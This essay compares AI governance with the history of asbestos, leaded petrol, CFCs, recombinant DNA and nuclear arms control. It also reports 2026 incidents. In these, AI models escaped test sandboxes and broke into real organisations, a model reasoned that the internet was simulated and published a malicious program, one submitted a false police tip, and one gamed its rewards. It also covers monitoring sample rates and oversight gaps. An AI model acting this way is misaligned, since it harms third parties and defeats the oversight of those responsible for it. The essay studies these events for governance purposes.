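It is better to start with the features that seem to have helped societies control earlier technologies, and see how many of them AI has, than to compare AI with a single technology. People usually choose one, and their choice tends to settle the argument in advance. For example, people who compare AI with the atomic bomb want international inspectors, while those who choose the internet want governments to leave engineers alone.

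### Six features that helped

The earlier cases suggest that a technology is easier to control when people know how it would cause harm, when there are few actors to regulate, and when the first failures are small and visible. It also helps if users have a substitute or a safer version, if experts agree about the danger, and if the technology has little military or commercial value. The table gives rough scores on these six features for today's most capable general-purpose AI systems and for five earlier cases, as they stood when the warning came or within the next few years.

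| Feature | Steamboat boilers | Asbestos | Leaded petrol | CFCs | Recombinant DNA | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known mechanism of harm | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Few actors | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Small, visible early failures | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Substitute or safer version | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Agreement on the danger | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
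| Low military or commercial value | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |

If "yes" counts as one point and "partly" as half a point, asbestos scores half a point, AI scores one and a half, and the others score three each. Asbestos therefore stands out as the worst case, but the scores cannot explain why leaded petrol took about 56 years to control and CFCs only 26. The list is useful as a checklist but not as a formula, because six features with three possible values allow 729 combinations and there are only five cases to learn from. Anyone who draws up such a list already knowing the outcomes will also tend to choose features that fit them.

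### Where the scores for AI are disputed

Some of the harm from AI is familiar. A criminal who uses a model to find a flaw in a bank's software is doing what criminals did before, but faster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some emerging risks have already caused documented harm, while others remain uncertain but could be severe. The most disputed of these risks is loss of control, in which developers train a system that pursues something other than what they intended and resists correction. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the American research organisation RAND, objected that catastrophic AI scenarios lacked the detail and rigour of the nuclear ones. Researchers have since seen models deceive their testers and resist shutdown in experiments, which makes the mechanism more concrete. But nobody can make an estimate for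 loss of control like the one Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland made in 1974 of how much ozone CFCs would destroy.

The number of actors depends on when one counts. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and they depend on advanced chips, which a few manufacturers make with machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. In this respect AI resembles leaded petrol, which the US government controlled quickly once it tried, because so few companies made the additive. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) describes the same opportunity for control, since both a nuclear explosion and a large language model require finite physical inputs.

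Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports two difficulties with this comparison. First, inspectors would find chips harder to detect than uranium because chips are not radioactive. Second, a developer can publish a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model. Publication can therefore increase the number of actors to regulate from a few to perhaps thousands.

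AI systems also fail in public every day, which gives engineers far more to learn from than the asbestos industry had. How well these small failures warn of a large one depends on whether they resemble its beginning, as the stuck valve at Davis-Besse resembled the one at Three Mile Island. When a chatbot invents a legal case, engineers learn little about whether a more capable system would hide its aims. A system that hid its aims well might show few visible signs of doing so.

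The "no" in the table may be slightly too strong, since substitutes exist for many particular uses. A laboratory predicting a protein's shape, for example, can use a specialised program that cannot write malware. But companies are spending so much on general-purpose AI because one system can do many jobs, which no substitute can. Developers can add safeguards, much as steamboat owners fitted better pumps, but they cannot yet show that a very capable system is safe.

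Experts disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is. In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and company heads signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Other scholars, including Blue and Hogan, think such warnings distract from harm AI is already doing. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists and superforecasters still disagreed widely about the risk after months of debate. The biologists at Asilomar also disagreed about how dangerous their research was, but they accepted common rules for doing it while they learned more.

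AI scores worst on value. In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) argues that the enormous sums private investors have staked on AI separate it from the atomic bomb. He repeats a colleague's remark that ending the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, would not have crashed the stock market.

AI may be just as valuable to armed forces. In a paper on international security, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, imagines a century of military science taking place every decade. Navies might then be able to find nuclear missile submarines, which deter an attack only while they stay hidden. OpenAI has an obvious interest in people believing its product matters this much, but a government does not need to be certain of a military advantage to fear that a rival will get it first. None of the five earlier cases had military value on that scale.

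### RAND's four comparisons

Vermeer compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He chose these four mainly because influential people had already proposed governing AI like one of them. Each way of governing worked only under certain conditions, so he asked what kind of AI future would meet those conditions rather than which approach was best overall.

| Model | What it needs | AI future it would fit |
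|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Agreement that the danger is severe, costly development, materials that inspectors can track | Dangerous AI that only well-funded organisations can build, using hardware that governments can monitor |
| Internet | Little danger to safety or security, developers with shared norms | AI that poses minimal risks |
| Genetic engineering | Researchers with shared norms, public bodies that they trust | Dangerous AI that many people can build |
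| Encryption | Control over the spread of software and knowledge | None; Vermeer treats it as a warning |

Nuclear controls have worked better than many people expected. President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only ten have ever acquired it, and one of them, South Africa, gave it up. Governments concentrated on controlling uranium, plutonium, tests and missiles because they could not take back a leaked secret.

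The internet developed under almost the opposite arrangement. The US government paid for the early research, kept out of most design decisions and in 1995 handed the main network over to private operators. Engineers still develop the technical standards by publishing proposals for anyone to comment on. The government gave up some power, and the engineers' standards body once refused its request to make lawful surveillance easier. This approach suited a technology that seemed to threaten hardly anyone when it was new, whereas people have been warning about AI since its early days.

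In the 1970s the US National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, warned the organisers of a conference on encryption that they might be breaking arms-export law. After newspapers and Congress took up the matter, the agency began talking to academics in 1979, and they agreed on a limited security review of research. That agreement broke down as banks and online shops came to need strong encryption. Export restrictions also encouraged engineers to build deliberately weak options into their standards, and researchers were still finding the resulting security holes in 2015 and 2023. Determined users outside the United States got strong encryption despite the restrictions. Vermeer concludes that governments should be wary of any plan for AI that depends on controlling software or model weights.

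Genetic engineering provides a second case of self-restraint after the one in 1974. By 2015 scientists were calling for a moratorium on changing the DNA of human embryos in ways that children would inherit. In 2018 a Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, announced that he had made such changes. Other researchers had known and had not stopped him. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. When scientists called for a worldwide moratorium in 2019, many leading colleagues opposed it. Vermeer points out that the biologists of 1974 had argued mostly about laboratory safety, a technical question they could make progress on. Editing embryos raised ethical questions that experiments could not settle, and it involved more people and more money.

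Vermeer's advice is weakest for the most worrying future, in which many people can build dangerous AI. He recommends something like the genetic engineering model for it, but lists controllable physical materials among that technology's advantages. Governments would lose that advantage because people could build dangerous models on ordinary computers. They would also lack a dominant funder such as the National Institutes of Health.

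The past case that an AI system most resembles could also change over time. A model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train resembles nuclear technology while its developer keeps the weights secret. Once another company publishes the weights of a similarly capable model, genetic engineering becomes the closer comparison. Published models have often followed the leading ones within months, so controls on chips may only delay the spread of a dangerous ability. The delay could still help if defenders used the time to prepare.

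### The nuclear analogy and its critics

Hatz's review covers 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They deal with the first years of the atomic age, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. The works on domestic rules are the most optimistic. Some recommend requiring AI developers, like nuclear plant operators, to show that they are keeping certain risks below a limit set in advance.

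Toby Ord studied wartime secrecy and found that Soviet spies had penetrated even the Manhattan Project. He concluded that an AI developer should not postpone safety work by counting on a long lead over its rivals, because its ideas will leak.

The Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946, would have given an international body a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve America's lead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 succeeded partly because by then the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from everyone else. An AI treaty that preserved one country's lead would probably fail for the same reason as the Baruch Plan did.

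Hatz argues that such comparisons are useful even if AI is very different from nuclear weapons, because they supply concepts such as deterrence, show which policies are likely to fail and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. But if similarities and differences both count as lessons, it is hard to see how the analogy could be useless. The review also includes only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so it probably misses researchers who studied that history and found nothing helpful.

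Critics of comparing AI to nuclear technology most often object that AI is a general-purpose technology. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* warns that the comparison raises false hopes of stopping models from spreading and draws attention away from economic uses and toward weapons. In *A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration*, Lilian Coral argues that the Human Genome Project, the public effort to read human DNA, is a better guide. That project is a good precedent for sharing benefits, but it had no comparable danger to contain.

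The history is also more complicated than either side tends to assume. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich rejects the story that the shock of Hiroshima persuaded world leaders to stop the bomb from spreading. After the war, they took more than a decade to set up the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes and which many people propose as a model for AI. Röhrlich also disputes the idea that nuclear technology came with a clear line between peaceful and military uses. Most crises over proliferation were arguments about where to draw that line, so the lack of one for AI looks less unusual.

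In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) worries about what the analogy encourages governments to do. She notes that in 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for advanced AI, and that the US energy secretary later called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". She would rather the government had time and space to deal with the threats.

She does accept one part of the comparison. An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent, and the head of an AI company can similarly decide alone to release a model. But a missile does its damage within the hour, whereas a model does harm later, when other people misuse it. Gibbons cites two experts who argue that nuclear weapons have no equivalent of releasing a powerful technology for the public to use and improve. A mistake with AI is sometimes easier to correct,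 because a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, though not weights that people have already downloaded.

Tooze suspects that all historical analogies are too comforting, because people tend to choose stories that ended tolerably. This seems unfair to those who mention nuclear war to alarm people, but the bias is real. If Vasili Arkhipov had agreed to fire his submarine's nuclear torpedo in 1962 and nuclear war had followed, nobody would now be studying nuclear arms control as a model. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) draws the more modest lesson that governing AI at home is more urgent than designing international frameworks.

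### Asilomar as a model for AI

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on catastrophic risks, invited AI researchers, company leaders and scholars to the Asilomar conference centre. They drew up 23 voluntary principles, which thousands of people later signed. Blue and Hogan criticize many of these as vague. For example, one calls for "constructive and healthy" exchange between researchers and policymakers without defining "healthy". By contrast, biologists could use the containment levels that came out of the 1975 meeting to work out which laboratory they needed.

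The Institute called for a halt after publishing its principles, whereas the biologists had called for one before agreeing on theirs. In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Institute's open letter asked all laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Vermeer observes that developers promptly ignored it, including many who had written or signed it.

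The proposed pause on AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 lacked several of the conditions that made the 1974 moratorium possible. There was no agreed measure of how powerful a system was, so a laboratory could not easily tell whether it was complying. AI companies also did not depend on one public funder that could write rules for them. Above all, they were competing for a market. Paul Berg had warned in 2008 that once company scientists dominated a field, "it will simply be too late" for this kind of self-government.

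Another difference is that the biologists could test their fears on mice within a few years, while nobody has an equally direct and safe test of whether people would keep control of a system more capable than themselves. Blue and Hogan say the biologists discussed laboratory safety, which they understood, while the AI meeting discussed speculative dangers. But the biologists' fears were speculative too.

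The letter also divided AI researchers. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that its talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerated what the technology could do and drew attention away from the companies responsible for it. AI has since advanced much faster than most forecasters expected, which makes the first criticism less convincing. The second still applies because a company is responsible for its system however powerful the system is.

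The polygraph, or lie detector, shows what can happen when only some users of a technology face rules. According to Issues in Science and Technology, an American court in the 1920s refused to accept polygraph evidence because scientists did not generally accept the method. Employers faced no such restriction, and by 1983 they and others outside the federal government were giving more than a million tests a year to job applicants. AI has many more uses than the polygraph, so a strict rule for one use may not cover most of the others.

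### Forecasting from several cases

A forecaster can avoid choosing a favourite analogy by using several cases and giving more weight to those that share more features with AI. The first step is to ask something specific. "Will AI go well?" has no historical counterpart, but "How long will governments take to control a particular harm after the first credible warning?" does. Since AI covers many dangers, as Edward Parson observed of loosely defined technologies, each needs its own forecast. The forecaster should then choose the cases and score their features before calculating anything, because it is tempting to drop a case that gives an unwelcome answer. If case *i* has weight *w* and took *L* years to control, the estimate is

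estimated lag = Σ(wᵢ × Lᵢ) / Σwᵢ

The following example is only illustrative. It uses the four cases in the first table with both a warning and a date of effective control. "Yes" counts as 1, "partly" as 0.5 and "no" as 0. Each case's weight is 6 minus the sum of the differences between its score and AI's score on each feature.

| Case | Weight | Years from warning to effective control |
|---|---|---|
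| Asbestos | 5 | about 92 |
| Leaded petrol | 4.5 | about 56 |
| CFCs | 3.5 | about 26 |
| Steamboat boilers | 2.5 | 36 |

The estimate is then

(5 × 92 + 4.5 × 56 + 3.5 × 26 + 2.5 × 36) / 15.5 ≈ 58 years

This estimate is unreliable, but it shows that the choice of cases matters more than the weights. Removing the weights lowers it by only five years, to about 53, while keeping the weights but leaving out asbestos lowers it to 41. A fair summary would be a range of roughly 25 to 90 years, with a note that this is probably too pessimistic about ordinary hazards, since these cases are famous partly because control took so long.

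The four cases may give too optimistic a picture of how military uses of AI will be governed, because none of them had great military value. Nuclear weapons did, but they are missing because nobody can give a date when governments brought them under control. A forecaster interested in the military uses of AI should include nuclear weapons as a case that is still unresolved after at least eighty years.

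The forecaster should also write down in advance what would change the scores. If a serious accident persuaded nearly all experts of the danger, "agreement" would change from "no" to "yes" and the estimate would fall to about 54 years. A reliable way to show that a system is safe would improve the score for safer versions. If people could train dangerous models on ordinary computers, AI would lose its half-point for having few actors and would resemble asbestos even more closely.

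## How AI governance compares with the historical record so far

People began warning about intelligent machines long before anyone could build one. In a BBC radio talk in 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing wondered whether people could keep such machines subservient, perhaps by turning off the power at strategic moments. The mathematician Norbert Wiener published a more definite warning in *Science* in 1960. He pointed to a program that had learned to play draughts better than the man who wrote it. He argued that people who give a task to a machine that acts too fast to interrupt should be sure its purpose is the one they really want. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good predicted that a machine cleverer than any person would design even cleverer ones. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it told them how to keep it under control.

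Experts disagreed from the start. Arthur Samuel, who had written the draughts program, replied to Wiener in the same journal that a machine has no will of its own.

### The four dates for AI

Wiener's article is the best candidate for the early warning, because it described both a harm and how it would come about. One later starting point is 2016, when Dario Amodei, then at Google, and five colleagues explained in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* how a system that learns by trial and error might get a high score without doing the task as intended, or cause damage while pursuing its goal. Many politicians took notice only in 2023, after the statement on extinction.

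The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains the first binding rules for this kind of danger. China had regulated public chatbots in 2023, but mainly to control their content. According to *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026), the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. The rules therefore took effect 65 years after Wiener's article, nine years after the 2016 paper and two years after the 2023 statement.

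For most of those 65 years there was nothing to regulate, so the long wait reflects how early Wiener was more than how slow governments were. The two-year figure makes governments look faster than they were, because by 2023 researchers had been describing the problem in technical detail for some time. Nine years is probably the fairest figure. It is longer than the wait for a rule on CFCs or recombinant DNA and much shorter than the wait for one on asbestos or leaded petrol.

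No government has achieved effective control of AI, and it is not clear what that would look like. The harm from AI systems acting against their developers' wishes has been small so far, mostly break-ins at a few organisations.

### Company promises

Until recently, the most detailed limits on advanced AI were those that companies set for themselves in safety frameworks, their published plans for what they will do as their models become more dangerous. Anthropic released its first, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined levels of capability and the protections each level required. The company promised to pause development and release if it could not put the protections in place in time, as the research institute GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Legislators in California, New York and the EU later drew on such frameworks when writing their own rules.

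On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise to pause that it had made 29 months earlier. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company also blamed a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the fixed trigger with a safety roadmap, published risk reports and outside reviews. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

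The executive's reasoning is hard to fault on its own terms. A company that stops while its rivals continue loses a great deal of business and delays the dangerous model only slightly. But this was just as true in September 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. The biologists' moratorium of 1974 avoided the problem of rivals continuing because every laboratory took part.

Anthropic has slowed some of its work without being required to. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of training in February 2026 after a model learned to game its rewards, and that in April it stopped changing its training tasks for about a month while it repaired them. Anthropic now says it wants the whole industry to adopt a lawful and verifiable way of slowing down together. DuPont took a similar position on CFCs in 1986, when it accepted a limit that would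 also bind its competitors. A company can sincerely support such a limit without losing anything until someone makes it a rule.

Promises made to a government have had mixed results as well. Seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023, and eight more followed in September (The White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The scores varied widely, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83 per cent. This method measures openness as much as conduct, since a company that kept a promise without disclosing it would lose marks. Still, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has kept its commitments if it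 discloses nothing.

### Small failures that nobody saw

AI systems fail often enough for engineers to learn from the failures, as steamboats did, but in 2026 it became clear that these failures can go unnoticed for a long time.

On 18 July a Claude model was in an automated test in which it visited random web pages, invented tasks and carried them out. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it filled in the tip form, posing as a possible witness. Anthropic discovered this in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police had also missed the tip, because the email about it had gone to spam. After Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 October, the police called the delay "unacceptable".

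Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that an AI model's instructions forbade it to log in, buy things or submit anything destructive, but did not mention forms. A list of forbidden actions, like a list of dangerous pathogens, covers only what somebody has thought of. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had exploited flaws in outside servers and worked around restrictions to reach paid data.

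More serious incidents had come to light in July. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), identifies six runs in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models were supposed to be hacking fictional targets. Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with an outside contractor, they did. The earliest break-ins dated from April, about three months before anyone noticed. Anthropic had by then managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had detected anything.

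When a boiler burst at a crowded dock, everyone knew within seconds. Six bad runs among 141,006 are about one in 23,500, and the only sign of them was in logs that nobody had read closely. Anthropic had been running automated reviews on only a sample of most such records. If a reviewer checks a random share *s* of the runs, the chance of finding at least one of the six is

1 − (1 − s)⁶

A company that checks a sample of 1 per cent of its runs has about a 6 per cent chance of catching at least one of the six. With a sample of 10 per cent, the chance rises to about 47 per cent, so the company is still more likely than not to miss all six. In September Anthropic extended its search to 481 million transcripts and found four cases of models reaching the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

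### What changed after the incidents

The response was fast once somebody had looked. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement, found the break-ins a day later, and published its account on 30 July. By contrast, the warning from Davis-Besse had not reached Three Mile Island after eighteen months.

Anthropic paused its hacking tests and had added several layers of protection by the end of August. Monitoring software now blocks attempts to leave a test environment as they happen and alerts a person. The company also isolated its riskier tests more strongly. It asked outside testers to check before each test that the environment is sealed, and to tell the model what it may not do rather than telling it that the internet is unavailable. These measures are good examples of embedded precaution. In October, after finding the false murder tip and other incidents, Anthropic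 cut off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could show that its monitoring worked.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the break-ins. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model's aims or conduct differ from what its developers intended. A month later it said they reflected both. One model wrote in its reasoning that publishing a malicious program would be wrong if the internet was real. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the date was 2026, and published the program. Anthropic called this motivated reasoning. Another model recognised that it had reached a real company and carried on. A newer model stopped when it realised its target was real. This is encouraging but, as Anthropic says, three incidents are too few to show a trend.

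These failures are more useful than a chatbot's invented legal case because they resemble the early stages of the accident people fear most. A system that breaks out of a test to complete its task does, on a small scale, roughly what Wiener described. The failures were also mild by luck. The models used mostly basic techniques and pursued only the exercise they were given, and the malicious program was online for about an hour.

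Most of what outsiders know about these events comes from the companies. Anthropic has voluntarily arranged for METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, to review the July incidents. August (2026) reports in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* that some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs for weeks before anyone outside found out. August, who audits AI systems, also describes a university chatbot that had begun opening students' personal records without needing them. The engineers fixed it and wrote nothing down. Most of the organisations she audits keep no record of such near misses. The EU's duty to report serious incidents with high-risk AI systems starts only in December 2027 and would not cover near misses.

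She proposes that governments require developers to register their most advanced models, report incidents by a legal deadline and give auditors access to their test environments. Auditors would benefit from the last requirement. But a legal deadline alone might lead companies to search their logs less thoroughly, and AI developers have no equivalent of the confidential system that protects pilots who report their mistakes.

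Companies could also build something like this themselves. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj recommends the nuclear industry's self-regulation as a model, but nuclear operators also had a regulator that could close their plants.

### The White House accord

The American government's main response to these failures was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed it on 29 September 2026. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). President Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called it "a start".

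On 3 December the companies agreed to the accord's first deadlines. By 31 December each is to form a team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have a committee of its board review compliance. The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, so the summer's incidents clearly influenced them. But as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

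This arrangement has the main defects of the steamboat Act of 1838, since each company writes its own standards and chooses and pays its auditor. It also lacks the force of law, which the Act had.

Companies also hire the accountants who audit their finances, and that system works tolerably well because governments require the audit, outside bodies write the accounting standards, and an auditor who signs a false report can be sued or lose their licence. None of these conditions will apply to AI audits in January 2027. If companies publish the first audits, regulators could still use them to work out what a proper standard would contain. Burke's survey of the failings of the 1838 law helped Congress in much the same way before 1852.

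### The first test of the EU's law

The EU's AI Act is stronger on paper. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, and the Commission can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

In October 2026 the Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the summer's break-ins, after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission has said only that it is assessing the companies' replies. Even so, it acted within three months of gaining its powers, whereas British inspectors brought two prosecutions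 under the asbestos rules in 37 years.

It is less certain whether the law applies. The Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers incidents that happened during testing (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The people who spoke to Bloomberg about the planned investigations thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk.

The exemption comes from treating AI as a product that can hurt the public only after somebody sells it, which was true of saccharin and mostly true of cars. But developers test a new model before they know what it can do, often with its safeguards switched off, so testing may be one of the most dangerous stages. The recombinant DNA guidelines of 1976 handled this better because they applied from the laboratory stage. If the Commission loses on this point, the EU will need to amend the Act to cover the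 kind of failure that has so far worried people most.

### How fast the rules and the models are moving

Congress took 14 years to replace its ineffective steamboat law of 1838. Between the mid-1830s and the late 1840s, traffic on the western rivers roughly quadrupled, while the boats kept the same basic engine and boiler. The inspectors of 1852 therefore dealt with more machines, but of a familiar kind.

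AI has changed much more in much less time. ARC-AGI-3 tests players on small, unfamiliar games whose rules they have to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all of the games, and the best AI models scored under 1 per cent. By November Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 per cent on the standard version, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and gained its powers over general-purpose models 64 months later, which is eight times as long as AI models took to go from under 1 per cent to 79 per cent.

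The comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat. Scores on a single test often jump once models acquire the basic skill it requires, and the ability to solve games does not measure danger. Legislators can write rules that do not depend on a model's exact abilities, such as a duty to report break-ins. But a rule that names a threshold or a test can go out of date while legislators are still debating it.

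One way to compare the two cases is to count doublings. Steamboat traffic doubled about twice in the 14 years between the two laws. If the use or ability that matters for AI doubles every year, the same growth would take two years, and a government would have only that long to correct its first mistake. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI are already 16 months old, and the Commission has yet to open its first case.

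Rules can change quickly when no legislature is involved. Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026 and three more versions by the end of May. The National Institutes of Health also revised its recombinant DNA guidelines often, but it was setting rules for other people. A company that can revise its own rules this quickly can also drop them within a month.

Safety work can fall behind technical capability even when a company has every reason to close the gap and can do so without new legislation. Anthropic admits that by the spring of 2026 it was producing new training tasks faster than it could vet them. When it stopped to check, it found problems with more than 10 per cent of the tasks in use. Its security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences.

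### Whether it will take a crisis

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the British policy institute Chatham House, argues that binding global rules may become possible only after an AI disaster makes the consequences of inaction too great to ignore. It attributes the deadlock to national interests rather than a lack of foresight. The paper says the United States has no incentive to constrain its own industry by treaty, China cannot accept inspectors who would see its companies' models, and other countries want access to the technology more than they want to restrict it.

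The precedents that Wilkinson and colleagues cite are fairly strong. Five months after Chernobyl, governments adopted a convention that requires countries to notify one another of nuclear accidents. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter capital rules for banks. In both cases the institutions already existed. The International Atomic Energy Agency was 29 years old when the Chernobyl reactor exploded, and central bankers had been meeting in Basel to discuss bank supervision since the 1970s. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare now, by drafting treaties in advance, agreeing on which risks are unacceptable and giving public AI safety institutes a formal role in an emergency.

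In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) take the opposite view, that people can govern a global danger by deciding to. They argue that the world has done this before with risks from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do it for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to run the international body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons.

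Smallpox eradication is probably the best example of countries acting together without a sudden disaster to prompt them. The World Health Assembly committed itself to eradicating the disease in 1959, on a Soviet proposal that the United States later backed with money and staff, and by 1980 smallpox was gone. But smallpox had been killing people for centuries, so nobody had to act on a prediction, and no industry made money from the virus. Nuclear weapons better fit the view that governance follows crises. The treaty that banned most nuclear tests came in August 1963, ten months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is a clearer case of foresight, since it banned nuclear weapons in orbit before any country had stationed one there, though neither superpower thought it was giving up much.

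The ozone treaty partly supports both views, since the ozone hole probably prompted the first cuts, but scientists and diplomats had already been working on the problem for a decade. On the whole, the cases favour Chatham House's view when a technology is already valuable and widely used, as AI is.

Crises are still an unreliable way to get rules. Wilkinson and colleagues picked most of their cases because action followed, and they treat the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a cautionary tale. The 1977 influenza pandemic, which probably began in a laboratory or a vaccine trial, led to no new treaty. The *Moselle* explosion led Congress to pass a law that did not work. The break-ins of 2026 were alarming enough to bring company heads to the White House, but the result was a page of voluntary promises. Supporters of the view that crises produce rules can reply that those incidents were too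 small, but no failure to act could prove them wrong unless they say beforehand how large a crisis has to be.

The diplomatic deadlock has eased slightly since Chatham House published the paper in March. In September the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

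None of this binds either country. The incident channel may be the most useful part, if both governments use it. If an AI system escaped from an American test and broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing would need to know within hours whether it was an accident or an attack. But Anthropic took about three months to discover break-ins by its own models.
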